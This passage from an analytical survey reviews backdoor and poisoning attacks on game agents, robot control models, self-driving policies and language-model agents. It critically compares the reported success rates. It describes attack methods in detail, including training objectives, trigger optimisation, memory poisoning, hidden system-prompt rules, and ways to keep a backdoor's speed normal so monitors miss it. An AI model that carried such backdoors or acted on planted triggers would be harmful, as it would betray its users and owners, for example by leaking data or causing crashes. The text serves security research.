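The size of the damage isn't comparable across these rows. An evenly matched competitor wins about half its games at best, so its win rate can fall less than that of a team that normally wins 95% of its battles. The studies also use different games and show the trigger for different lengths of time.

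The same difference affects which owners would notice an attack. A competitive agent's owner expects frequent defeats. If the attacker triggered the four-legged BackdooRL agent in one game out of ten, its win rate would fall from 49.9% to 47.3%, and the owner would need about 1,500 games before the drop reached two standard errors. By contrast, a clean eight-agent team trained with VDN loses only 4.4% of its battles, so two defeats in a row would occur by chance in only about one in 500 pairs of battles.

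Noticing a team's failure is easier than identifying the agent responsible. In the BLAST recordings, the backdoored agent's teammates die first and it dies last, so anyone judging by the casualties would suspect the untampered agents. Replacing one member at a time with a trusted agent could help, provided that the tester also reproduces the enemy's movements.

The trigger itself may look normal to an observer. Wang and colleagues describe their motionless opponent as indiscernible to the human eye, and Chen and colleagues note that such triggers are rare, last several steps and depend on how the agents interact. The backdoor may be easier to detect from the victim's action probabilities, but the warning sign differs between settings. In Breakout, Yu and colleagues found that agents with TrojDRL's backdoors behaved more variably than clean agents. In humanoid Sumo, where a clean agent already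 varies its behaviour in response to its opponent, BackdooRL's victims were abnormally consistent.

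## Backdoors in robots and self-driving vehicles

In StarCraft, the victim receives an enemy's position as an exact number, but a robot has to measure its surroundings with imperfect sensors. An attacker outside the robot usually can't edit the camera feed, so they have to put something in front of the camera, such as a printed patch. The patch appears to change size and shape as the camera moves past it, and its colours change with the light. For these reasons, *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* considers pixel patches a poor way to attack cars.

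A robot moves continuously and sends new commands many times a second. One odd command may have little effect, so the triggered policy often has to keep misbehaving as new observations arrive. A real crash can also break the machine or injure someone, and it can't be undone by a reset as it can in a simulator. Most of the experiments below count failed tasks without measuring severity, so leaving a toy apple on the table can count as much as a collision.

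### Printed patches and sensors out of the attacker's reach

Many mobile robots combine a camera with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with a laser. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, point out that an attacker can put a patch on the floor but can't control the LiDAR readings. Write the observation as s = (x, z), where x is the camera image and z holds the LiDAR distances. The trigger changes only the image:

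δ(s) = (δ(x), z)

The same patch can therefore appear with very different values of z, so a policy that learned to respond to the patch in an open room might not respond to it beside a wall.

Their attack, DGBA, trains the policy on a whole distribution of patches instead of one. It uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image in small steps. The attacker starts with a clean policy and repeats the following steps:

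1. The policy drives a simulated robot and learns from the results with PPO, as in honest training.
2. The attacker selects the 5% of steps with the largest advantages, whether positive or negative.
3. For each selected step, the diffusion model generates a patch to suit the camera image. The attacker varies the patch's size, angle and brightness, sometimes covers part of it, and pastes it into the lower part of the image.
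4. The attacker trains the policy to output the target speed and turning rate at these steps.
5. The attacker freezes the policy and adjusts the diffusion model so that its patches push the policy closer to the target.

The target behaviour was to turn left, turn right, drive straight or stop. After training in simulation, the policies ran on a real TurtleBot3, which had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The experimenters printed one generated patch and laid it on the robot's route. All the attacks in the table used β = 5% of training steps. Each cell gives the share of runs without the trigger in which the robot reached its goal, then the share of runs with the trigger in which it carried out the target behaviour. TRPO is a learning algorithm related to PPO.

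| Attack | PPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% / – | 93.4% / – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% / 34.5% | 82.5% / 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% / 57.0% | 88.2% / 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% / 21.3% | 87.9% / 11.9% |
| DGBA | 89.1% / 83.5% | 90.7% / 76.3% |

Unlike Daze's TurtleBot test, this one produced success rates, but it doesn't include a clean policy's response to the patch. That comparison matters because one of the targets is driving straight, which a clean robot often does anyway.

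It's also unclear why the distribution of patches helps. Huang and colleagues argue that averaging over many patches makes the attack less sensitive to changes in z. But a fixed patch also appears with many LiDAR readings during training, the diffusion model doesn't receive those readings, and the deployed robot encounters one printed patch, not an average. Varied patches may instead help by teaching the policy to tolerate differences in printing, lighting and angle.

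The experiments fit both explanations. DGBA's success rate on the PPO robot fell to 43.4% with a single fixed patch, to 56.7% without the variations in size, angle and brightness, and to 51.6% when the attacker poisoned random steps. A test that kept the image constant and changed only the LiDAR readings would help distinguish between the two explanations.

DGBA also needs more access than its stated threat model suggests. Under that threat model, the attacker alters only a small fraction of the training data, but step 4 adds a separate update to the policy, which someone who only supplied data couldn't make. Poisoning more steps brought little benefit. At β = 15%, the attack succeeded 89.4% of the time, but the robot reached its goal in only 81.6% of runs without the trigger.

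### Other vehicles as the trigger

On a road, attackers can use their own driving as the trigger. *Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) attacks a policy that controls one automated car to prevent traffic jams. When people drive around a ring road, small differences in speed can grow into waves of braking and acceleration, even without an obstacle. A single car that adjusts its speed well can smooth out these waves. The policy receives the speeds and positions of the vehicles around the car, and the trigger is a particular combination of these values that a malicious driver can help create.

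In the congestion attack, the automated car brakes hard while another vehicle follows closely, or accelerates at a moment that starts a new wave. The wave travels away from the attacker, which makes its source hard to find. In the insurance attack, the automated car speeds up as the attacker's car in front slows down, and the attacker claims for the damage. The target acceleration a⁺ satisfies

vτ + a⁺τ² > d + v_f τ

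where v is the automated car's speed, v_f is the speed of the car in front, d is the gap and τ is a short time. In words, the automated car covers more than the gap plus the distance the car in front travels. As the gap shrinks the condition stays true, so the trigger remains active until the crash.

Wang and colleagues implanted the backdoor by retraining a finished policy on a mixture of its normal actions and malicious accelerations in triggered states. They chose trigger values close to genuine traffic data to make the poisoned records harder to spot. In a traffic simulator with one-lane and two-lane ring roads, the backdoor reduced the ordinary return by at most 1%, and the triggers caused congestion or crashes.

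The 2025 multi-vehicle attack uses the paths of two cars over time as its trigger. In the simplest version, the victim suddenly turns left when both cars overtake it at the same moment. The attacker describes the trigger in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when events happen. A formula can require each car to enter a certain region within a certain time window. The attacker then simulates the two cars, changing their starting positions and speeds at random until their paths satisfy the formula, and adds the resulting recordings to the victim's training data with altered actions and rewards.

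The backdoor's trigger was simultaneous overtaking, but at first it also responded to similar traffic, such as a single overtaking car. The victim failed every test with traffic that closely resembled the trigger. For each poisoned recording, the researchers then added one that showed correct driving in similar traffic. This cut the failure rate in these tests to between 0% and 11%, but it doubled the number of recordings an attacker has to supply.

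The tests used the driving simulator MetaDrive and β = 10% of the training data. The table shows how often an agent trained with the offline algorithm CoptiDICE failed to reach its destination, with 100 drives per cell.

| Map | Clean agent | Backdoored, no trigger | Both cars overtake | One brakes, one overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Medium | 23% | 15% | 100% | 73% |
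| Hard | 18% | 33% | 100% | 56% |

The third column refers to the agent with the simultaneous overtaking trigger. Its failure rate without the trigger nearly doubled on hard maps, which an owner might notice. The attack's success also depended on the learning algorithm. An agent trained by plain imitation failed in 31% of drives on the hard maps with the trigger and 35% without it, so the trigger did not make it fail more often. The researchers nevertheless describe the attack as successful on all three algorithms they compared.

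Both driving attacks have been demonstrated only in simulation. The MetaDrive simulator gives the agent clean measurements instead of raw camera or LiDAR data. A real car would first have to detect and track the attackers' vehicles, and errors in doing so could hide the trigger or produce a false one.

### Robots that learn from demonstrations

A vision-language-action model receives camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements. For a robot arm, each movement is typically seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Users can download models such as OpenVLA and π₀ and fine-tune them on demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing a task correctly.

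An attacker can replace a share β of the demonstrations with ones that contain the trigger and the attacker's movements. Ordinary training then minimises

−E_clean[log π(a | s)] − E_poisoned[log π(a⁺ | δ(s))]

The first term trains the model to do its tasks, and the second trains it to follow the backdoor. The objective uses no rewards. An attacker who fine-tunes the model for someone else, or releases a fine-tuned model, can also change this objective.

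Most of these attacks use LIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks. Its Spatial, Object and Goal suites vary the layout, the objects and the goals, while the Long suite has longer tasks. Each suite contains ten tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task.

### Making the robot fail

*BadVLA* (2025) presents an attack with no target action. It makes the robot fail by separating two objectives that would otherwise compete, learning the trigger and learning the task. In the first stage, the attacker changes only the perception network f, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Training minimises the average of

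‖f(s) − f₀(s)‖² − α‖f(δ(s)) − f(s)‖²

where f₀ is the original perception network and α sets the balance. The first part keeps the features of ordinary images the same. The second pushes the features of triggered images far away from them. In the second stage, the attacker freezes f and trains the rest of the model on clean demonstrations only. The rest of the model therefore never learns what to do with the features of a triggered image, and the arm moves erratically when they occur.

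The arm usually starts normally, then drifts off course over several steps as its errors compound. The attack has no poisoning rate in the usual sense, because its first stage uses a triggered version of every training image.

A backdoored OpenVLA model completed 95% to 97% of LIBERO tasks without its trigger, a block of pixels, and none with it. A red mug was almost as effective a trigger. The clean model still completed at least 93% of tasks with the mug in view, so the mug alone doesn't explain the failures. The success rate of another model, SpatialVLA, fell from 70% to 0% on each of three tasks in a different simulator, SimplerEnv. All these results, including those with the mug, come from simulation.

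BadVLA is less effective when the trigger is an ordinary part of the scene. An, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FlowHijack*, adapted it to π₀ and used an inverted cup as the trigger. The robot failed only 11% of the time on the Goal suite and 13% on the Spatial suite, compared with 100% for a white pixel block. They suggest that a good vision model learns similar features for upright and inverted cups, while BadVLA has to push those features apart.

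FlowHijack leaves this conflict aside and attacks the way π₀ generates movements. π₀ uses flow matching, which starts with random noise ε and gradually turns it into a short sequence of movements A. Between the start, τ = 0, and the end, τ = 1, the intermediate result is

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

The network learns the velocity A − ε, which points from the noise ε to the correct movements A. The attacker trains it to output A⁺ − ε instead when the trigger is present and τ is at most 0.4, where A⁺ is the malicious sequence. In one version, A⁺ holds the arm in a fixed pose. In another, it adds a small constant offset to the normal movements, so the gripper closes beside the object. An extra term keeps the size of the velocity normal. Without it, the hand's speed peaked at about three times the usual maximum, which a simple speed monitor would detect.

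An and colleagues say that the later stages of generation amplify the early error, but this isn't true in general. If the observation fully determined the correct movements, an exact velocity would be (A − A_τ)/(1 − τ), which points to A from any starting point, so the later stages would undo the error. Their results suggest that some correction of this kind happens. When the attacker altered only the stages up to τ = 0.1, the robot failed in 23.9% of triggered tests, compared with 100% when the attacker altered the stages up to τ = 0.4. With the longer range, the altered behaviour may simply carry over into the later stages, because one network handles all of them.

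In the main tests, 10% of the demonstrations were poisoned, or five per task. When the offset attack used a scene condition as its trigger, the failure rate ranged from 67% to 100%, depending on the suite. The backdoor could be quite specific. On the Goal suite, an inverted cup nearly always caused failure, but an upright cup or one on its side did so only about 10% of the time.

Some of the proposed triggers, such as a person in the background wearing a watch or a plaid shirt, would probably cause accidental failures because they would appear every day in many workplaces. *State Backdoor* (2026) describes using the position of the robot's arm at the start of the task as the trigger, so nothing has to be added to the scene.

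An and colleagues also tested FlowHijack on a real Franka arm, in ten desktop and kitchen tasks. In one case, a white bag in the background caused the gripper to stop short of an ink bottle and close without gripping it. They report consistent failures but give no success rates for these tests.

### Making the robot do the attacker's task

As with other agents, it is harder for an attacker to steer a robot to a chosen goal than to make it fail, because a robot arm must approach the right object, grasp it, lift it and put it in the right place.

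*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for attacks on vision-language-action models. Existing backdoors mostly made robots fail or freeze, so the paper also introduces BackdoorVLA, which makes the robot perform a long sequence of movements chosen by the attacker. The trigger combines an object in the scene with a fixed phrase in the instruction. The attacker adds both to 4% of the training demonstrations and replaces their movements with those of another task.

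On LIBERO, the triggered robot completed the attacker's sequence 75.4% of the time with OpenVLA, 51.6% with SpatialVLA and 48.2% with π₀-fast, a version of π₀ that generates movements differently. The attack succeeded less often on long tasks. OpenVLA's rate was 100% on the Object suite but 19.2% on the Long suite.

Averaged over the three models, the attack succeeded 66.7% of the time with the phrase alone, 46.2% with the object alone and 58.4% with both. With OpenVLA on the Goal suite, the phrase worked every time and the object only 5.3% of the time. An attacker who can put a cup on the table but can't change the user's instruction should therefore expect the object-only success rates.

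On a real Franka arm running π₀-fast, BackdoorVLA made the robot complete the attacker's sequence of actions in 50% of trials, about the same as in simulation. The robot completed 60% of its normal tasks. Another attack, which makes the robot open its gripper, had a 94% success rate in simulation with a red dot as the trigger, but 20% on the same arm with a small object as the trigger. BackdoorVLA's trigger phrase may explain the difference, since written words don't depend on lighting or camera angle.

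*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen et al., 2026) reduced the poisoning rate to 1% of demonstrations and left the instruction unchanged. The trigger is an object that the backdoored model is meant to pick up and put on a plate. With so few poisoned demonstrations, the model gets little practice at this task, and the many clean demonstrations tend to cancel what it learns. The attack addresses these problems in two stages.

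1. The attacker freezes the model and optimises the object's surface pattern, size and position. The aim is to draw the model's attention to this object and away from the one in the instruction, and to bring its movements closer to the target.
2. The attacker fine-tunes the model with two adapters, small sets of extra weights. Clean demonstrations update one adapter and poisoned demonstrations update the other. The attacker also adjusts updates that would harm ordinary performance, then merges both adapters into the model.

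The robot completed the attacker's task 78.2% of the time across four models and all four LIBERO suites. The best earlier attack, a version of BackdoorVLA, had a success rate of 15.5% with the same poisoning rate. Clean models never completed the attacker's task when the trigger was present.

The optimised object accounts for most of the gain. On the Spatial suite with OpenVLA-OFT, an improved OpenVLA, the full method reached 86.4%, compared with 20.4% without the first stage and 68.8% with a single shared adapter. The single-adapter result is closer to what an attacker could achieve by supplying demonstrations to someone else, who would probably fine-tune the model in the usual way. An attacker who controls the fine-tuning gains little from a low poisoning rate, since nobody else has to inspect the data.

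In the older attacks, the robot responded to the trigger, and its arm approached the object in nearly every episode. But with GoBA, one of these attacks, about half of all episodes failed between lifting the object and releasing it. Such an episode still counts as a success for an attacker who only wants the robot to fail at its own task. On the Goal suite with OpenVLA-OFT, GoBA stopped the robot's own task 94.2% of the time but completed the attacker's task only 35.6% of the time.

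The test on a real six-jointed robot arm used the model π₀.₅ and four tasks, each with 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations. The trigger was a blue cup, and the attack was meant to make the robot put it on a white plate. When the cup was present, the robot put it on the plate in 46 of 80 trials and failed its assigned task in 72. Without the cup, it completed its task in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 for a model trained without poisoned demonstrations.

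### Why the success rates can't be ranked

These studies use "attack success" for different quantities. An and colleagues count every failed task, including those that would have failed without the trigger. Li and colleagues count only completed target sequences for BackdoorVLA. *BadVLA* combines several success rates:

(1 − S_δ / C_δ) × (S / C)

capped at 100%, where S and C are the success rates of the backdoored and clean models without the trigger, and S_δ and C_δ are their rates with it.

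Suppose a clean model completes 80% of its tasks with or without the trigger. A backdoored model completes 60% without the trigger and 20% with it, and in half of its failures with the trigger, it completes the attacker's task instead. The attack success rate is then 80% by An and colleagues' measure, 56% by BadVLA's and 40% by BackdoorVLA's.

The table gives LIBERO results averaged over the four suites. The BadVLA row is for the pixel block, and the FlowHijack row is for the offset attack with scene triggers.

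| Attack | Model | β | Own task, no trigger (clean model) | With the trigger | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | OpenVLA | Not applicable | 95.9% (97.1%) | 100% fail | Not tested |
| FlowHijack | π₀ | 10% | 92.5% (94.2%) | 88.9% fail | No rates given |
| BackdoorVLA | OpenVLA | 4% | 87.6% | 75.4% complete target | Not tested |
| BackdoorVLA | π₀-fast | 4% | 75.5% | 48.2% complete target | 50% complete target |
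| *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* | Average of four | 1% | 87.4% (91.2%) | 78.2% complete target | 57.5% complete target (π₀.₅) |

Weak models often fail without a trigger, which can inflate the success rate of attacks meant to make them fail. In AttackVLA, SpatialVLA models with BackdoorVLA's backdoors completed only 14% to 23% of Long tasks without a trigger. If the model with BadVLA's backdoor was no better, it would have failed at least 77% of those tasks without a trigger, so its 100% attack success rate on them is weak evidence that the trigger caused the failures.

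The same attack's success rate can also vary widely between studies. BackdoorVLA's success rate with OpenVLA was 61.1% at a poisoning rate (β) of 2% in the original study, but 10.6% at β = 1% in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*. The lower poisoning rate may not be the only reason, because Huang and colleagues also used a different trigger object and different target movements.

Even the two target-completion rates from real robot arms, 50% and 57.5%, don't show which attack is better. The robots, models and tasks differed, and a phrase in the instruction helped only BackdoorVLA. The 57.5% rate, from 80 trials, also has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

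## How a trigger acts on a language-model agent

BackdoorVLA's trigger phrase worked more reliably than its trigger object, which is relevant to language-model agents because they receive nearly all their input as text. An agent's context mixes the user's words with web pages, tool results and saved notes, so an attacker who can't influence what the user writes may still be able to put a trigger in one of the other sources.

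### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to buy black running shoes for less than $80. The harness begins the context with the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions from whoever set up the agent. It then adds the request and any relevant notes from memory, such as the user's shoe size. The model writes a short plan, searches the shop, opens a product page, compares it with the request and places the order. The agent may then save a note for the next purchase.

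A trigger can enter through any text that the harness adds to the context along the way.

| Where the trigger lies | Example | Who can put it there |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The type of product the user wants | The user, usually without knowing it |
| A web page or tool result | A brand name in the search results | Anyone who can publish a listing |
| Retrieved memory | A note from an earlier purchase | Anyone who influenced the earlier session or can write to the memory |
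| The agent's own earlier output | The call that opens the checkout | Nobody has to, because the agent writes it during normal work |

A backdoor that responds to the agent's own progress can stay inactive through the early steps of a task. For example, an agent asked to delete one file might list the folder's contents as usual and then delete everything in it.

### Changing the result or only the route

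*Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) sorts backdoors by where the trigger appears and by whether they change the agent's final result.

- In a Query-Attack, the trigger is in the user's request and the final result changes. The agent may go wrong from its first search.
- In an Observation-Attack, the trigger is in something a tool returns. The agent works normally until then, and the final result changes.
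- In a Thought-Attack, the final result stays correct, but the agent reasons differently or uses a different tool on the way.

A Thought-Attack can do harm even when the agent's final output is correct. For example, if an agent always sends documents to a translation service the attacker chose, the user gets a correct translation, but the attacker can read the documents.

Yang and colleagues implanted all three by adding poisoned recordings to an agent's training data. In the shopping test, the Query-Attack made the agent respond to requests for sneakers by adding one brand's name to its first search and choosing only from that brand. In the Observation-Attack, the agent searched normally but bought the brand whenever it appeared in the results, even if other products were better. The model was LLaMA2-7B-Chat, which is small and old by current standards. In the table, β is the share of shopping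 recordings that were poisoned, and each success rate comes from 100 requests.

| Poisoned recordings | β | Query-Attack success | Observation-Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 5.4% | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 7.9% | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 10.2% | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 12.5% | 100% | 78% |

The clean agent in the top row, which serves as a control, sometimes buys the brand on its merits, so the backdoor accounts for about 69 of the 78 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that a trigger in a tool result is harder to learn than one in the request. That is plausible, but the two attacks also had different target behaviours and slightly different test requests.

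The triggered agents bought worse products. With 50 poisoned recordings, the Query-Attack agent's average score on sneaker requests was 48.3, compared with 61.8 for an agent trained on the same number of extra honest recordings. On other products, the two agents scored 60.8 and 61.7. The Query-Attack agent still completed 94% of sneaker purchases, compared with 84% for the honest agent, so it would look better to anyone who counted only completed orders.

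A seller who plants a backdoor in a shopping agent wants ordinary customers to trigger it as often as possible, whereas the attacker in most attacks on robots and games wants to avoid accidental activation because it usually exposes the backdoor. A tester who ordered sneakers would also trigger the seller's backdoor, but might notice only that the agent favored one brand.

For the Thought-Attack, Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B on about 4,000 recordings of tool use, including 80 translation tasks, and varied how many of the 80 used one translation tool, up to all of them. As the share rose, the agent chose that tool more often and still completed about as many tasks. Data collected without an attack in mind could easily use the same tool for every translation task, so inspecting the recordings alone wouldn't show whether someone had planned it.

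A detector designed for backdoored text classifiers, which looks for unusual internal activity in the model, missed most attacks when set to reject 5% of clean cases. It missed at least 95% of Query-Attack cases and all Observation-Attack cases when the step at which the trigger appeared was not specified. Specifying the step reduced the misses to between 83% and 91% for the Query-Attack and made no difference for the Observation-Attack.

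### Backdoor or prompt injection?

An agent can also buy the wrong product because it follows an instruction on a web page. This attack, called prompt injection, can work on a clean model. A backdoor trigger doesn't have to include an instruction for the behaviour it causes, but it works only if someone altered the model beforehand. For example, a request for sneakers could make an altered agent favour one brand.

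Prompt injection can be distinguished from a backdoor by comparing the agent's actions with those of a clean policy π, as Kiourti and colleagues did with returns. Prompt injection makes π(a⁺ | δ(s)) large, whereas a backdoor makes π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)) large for the backdoored policy π⁺ and leaves π(a⁺ | δ(s)) about as small as π(a⁺ | s).

Suppose a phrase on a product page makes a model suspected of having a backdoor send the user's address to a stranger in 90 of 100 runs. If a clean model does the same in 5 of 100 runs, the backdoor accounts for 85 of the 90 percentage points. If the clean model does so in 80, the phrase is mainly a prompt injection, and replacing the suspect model would do little to prevent the leak.

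A conditional instruction can look like a backdoor. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an invoice with a hidden instruction to forward it to an outsider, but only if the user asks to pay it. A request for a summary has no effect, but a later request for payment in the same session can activate the instruction. The paper classifies this as prompt injection, which seems right because a clean model can follow the instruction. The invoice supplies the condition and also the payload, which a backdoored model would already carry.

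### Poisoned memory

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) presents a harder case. Many agents keep a database of past requests and solutions. When a new request arrives, the agent retrieves the most similar entries and uses them as examples. To measure similarity, an embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers that works like a position on a map.

The attacker adds a few entries, each of which pairs a request containing the trigger with a harmful action. The attacker then searches for a trigger that moves any request into an otherwise empty part of the map, close to the poisoned entries. The search maximises

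(distance from ordinary requests) − λ × (spread of triggered requests)

where both quantities are averages and λ sets the balance. It also favours triggers that read naturally and lead the model to the harmful action. When a user's request contains the trigger, the agent retrieves the poisoned examples and tends to copy them. Without the trigger, it retrieves ordinary ones.

Chen and colleagues tested three agents with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 models. They added 20 poisoned entries to a driving agent's database of about 23,000, four to a question-answering agent's database of 10,000, and two to a healthcare-records agent's database of 700. They report a poisoning rate below 0.1%, but two in 700 is about 0.3%. Accuracy without the trigger fell by less than one percentage point on average.

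The abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, which corresponds to the 81.2% of triggered tests in which every entry the agent retrieved was poisoned. The intended harm, such as a collision, followed in 62.6% of tests. Even this figure may overstate the attacker's control. One version of the healthcare agent took the target action in only 7.7% of the tests with successful retrieval, but harm followed in 68.9% of tests, so most of that harm must have had another cause.

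The trigger has to be in the user's request, so besides poisoning the database, the attacker has to influence what the user types or control software that rewrites the request before it reaches the agent.

### Hidden rules in a system prompt

Someone who publishes a customised assistant can put a backdoor in its instructions. In *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied assistants that classify text. They added a rule to the instructions, which users could not read, to give a chosen label to any message with a certain feature, such as a particular word. On a spam-detection task, the word-based rule worked every time with all six models tested. GPT-4's accuracy on ordinary messages fell from 97.3% to between 94.0% and 95.8%, depending on the chosen label.

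Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a similar method in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* to make agents call harmful tools. They put poisoned examples of plans in the system prompt and a trigger in the user's request. The success rate averaged 42.1% across 13 models and ranged from 4.8% for Mixtral-8x7B to 100% for GPT-4o. The attack relies on the model's ability to follow examples, so a more capable model can be more vulnerable. But capability isn't the only factor, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed every task when it wasn't under attack and followed the poisoned examples only 17.5% of the time.

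Poisoned memories and hidden rules are backdoors if the policy is defined as the whole agent, including its instructions and memory, because someone altered the agent beforehand and the trigger would have little effect on an unaltered copy. They are not backdoors if only the model counts as the policy, since a clean model is responding to text in its context.

In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) accepts the broader use of the word "backdoor" but recommends always stating where the backdoor is. This is sensible because the location determines what the owner has to clean.

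| Case | Backdoor in the model? | Backdoor in the whole agent? | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction on a web page | No | No | Clearing the context and blocking the page |
| Poisoned memory (AgentPoison) | No | Yes | Rebuilding the memory from trusted records |
| Hidden rule in the system prompt | No | Yes | Restoring trusted instructions |
| Altered weights (Query-Attack) | Yes | Yes | Replacing the model |

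Replacing the model would leave a poisoned memory or a hidden rule in its instructions in place, and the new model would receive the same text. But people can read memories and instructions, unlike a rule in a network's weights. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, found that GPT-5.4 recognised every openly stated rule when given the instructions to inspect, but that disguised rules could escape detection.

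An injection can also change an agent lastingly. If the agent saves an instruction from a web page as a user preference, the instruction remains after the context is cleared. Chang and colleagues point out that the agent may later treat the saved instruction as trusted, even though it came from an untrusted page. A defence that restricts only untrusted text would then let it through.

### Comparing planning, memory and tools

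BackdoorAgent tests attacks on three stages of an agent's work: planning, memory and tool use. Feng and colleagues define a backdoor broadly, as a trigger that an attacker adds to the output of one stage and that later stages then reuse. This would include many prompt injections. The benchmark has four applications, each with its own measure of attack success:

- The question-answering agent gives a wrong answer.
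- The coding agent performs a destructive operation, such as deleting a database.
- The web agent buys the wrong item.
- The driving agent does something unsafe, such as stopping suddenly.

Feng and colleagues tested seven attacks, including AgentPoison, on closed and open models. The closed models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-Max. The web tests left out GPT-5 mini and used Qwen3-VL-235B instead of Qwen3-Max. The open models were DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Kimi K2, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-235B. BadAgent, which alters a model's weights through its training data, appears only in the results for open models.

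| Model family | Planning | Memory | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.58% | 77.97% | 60.28% |
| Claude | 10.43% | 54.82% | 23.07% |
| Gemini | 39.49% | 75.39% | 48.98% |
| Qwen | 35.41% | 55.45% | 54.45% |
| DeepSeek | 27.84% | 38.91% | 42.20% |

The GPT figures that Feng and colleagues describe as rates of "trigger persistence" are attack success rates for GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, averaged over the coding, question-answering and driving tasks. They measure how often the agent did what the attacker wanted, not how many steps the trigger survived or whether it passed from one stage to another.

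The averages leave out the web tasks. No attack on GPT-4o mini succeeded in more than 9% of web tests, so including them would lower the GPT figures to about 37%, 68% and 52%. The planning attack on Claude succeeded in 97.4% of web tests, so including them would roughly triple Claude's average for that attack, to 32%.

The stages are also compared using different attacks. The GPT planning figure comes from BadChain alone, while the tool figure combines AdvAgent, which succeeded 88% of the time on average, with DemonAgent, at 33%. A different choice of attacks could easily change the ranking of the stages.

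Feng and colleagues also conclude that many attacks leave the agent's normal accuracy largely intact, but some of the supporting figures are hard to interpret. In one question-answering test, GPT-5 mini had an attack success rate of 93.5% and an accuracy of 57.4%. If success means a wrong answer and both figures come from the same triggered runs, as the paper states, they can't add up to more than 100%, yet they add up to 150.9%.

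### Measuring how long a poisoned text lasts

Measuring persistence requires tracking the attacker's text across sessions. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added an instruction once to a tool result in an agent's first session, then gave the agent further tasks. They checked separately whether the memory system stored the instruction, whether it supplied it in later sessions, and whether the agent acted on it. The instruction worked on a clean model, so this was prompt injection that persisted through memory.

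The table gives results for GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems. "Stored" is a share of runs, and the other columns are shares of all later sessions.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% |

How often a memory system stores the instruction is a poor measure of the danger. Graphiti stored the instruction almost as often as A-MEM but retrieved it far less, and even A-MEM's agent usually ignored the instruction after retrieving it. Tailoring the instruction to each memory system raised the figures in the last column to between 9.3% and 46.3%. Sometimes the agent obeyed the instruction and saved a record of doing so, which gave later sessions another copy to retrieve.

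The attack was weaker when the memory already held about 48 harmless conversations and the tasks were more varied. The agent never acted on the instruction when it used Letta, and did so in 5.3% of later sessions when it used Memora. But each run had many sessions, and the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of the Memora runs.

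## Training a backdoor into a language-model agent

A poisoned memory stops working once the owner rebuilds it, but a backdoor in a model's weights reaches everyone who downloads the model. Wang, Xue and colleagues presented an early attack of this kind on language-model agents in *BadAgent* (2024). They fine-tuned three open models, with 6 to 13 billion parameters, on recordings of agents at work, after altering some of the recordings. In operating-system tasks, a phrase in the user's request made the agent download and run a malicious program. In web tasks, the trigger was in the environment and was either a hidden button, which the agent clicked, or a particular product, which it bought.

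The attack succeeded in 85% to 100% of triggered tests, depending on the model, the task and the fine-tuning method. The agents never took the harmful action without the trigger. The tests were small, though. Every success rate on the operating-system tasks is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 test cases.

Wang and colleagues needed at most 500 poisoned examples, but these made up half of the fine-tuning data in the main experiments. That share is uncertain because the paper's comparison of poisoning rates labels the same results "100%". At a labelled rate of 20%, the operating-system attack worked every time with one fine-tuning method but only 35% of the time with the other.

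### A hundred poisoned recordings

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, looked for the smallest number of poisoned training examples that makes a backdoor work. Their attacker supplies recordings of an agent at work to a developer who is fine-tuning a customer-service agent. In the poisoned recordings, the agent encounters the trigger and then sends the customer's data to an outside server. Adding 40 poisoned recordings to the developer's 4,000 clean ones had no effect, but the attack succeeded 1.0% of the time with 80 and 97.1% of the time with 100. For a web-browsing agent with about 45,000 clean examples, 225 poisoned ones were the fewest that had any effect, and 454 gave a success rate of 99.1%.

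The jump between 80 and 100 recordings is so steep that the threshold probably depends on training details and is unlikely to be 100 in general. The threshold also depends on the model. With 200 poisoned recordings, the attack worked 47.0% of the time on a 3-billion-parameter model and 99.7% of the time on three larger ones.

The wording of the trigger mattered even more. In the web tasks with β at 5%, a trigger made of natural-sounding text worked 98.2% of the time, while an equally long string of random identifiers worked 8.4% of the time. Raising β to 25% increased the random string's success rate to 59.0%, but the agent's success rate on its ordinary tasks fell from 21.6% to 11.4%.

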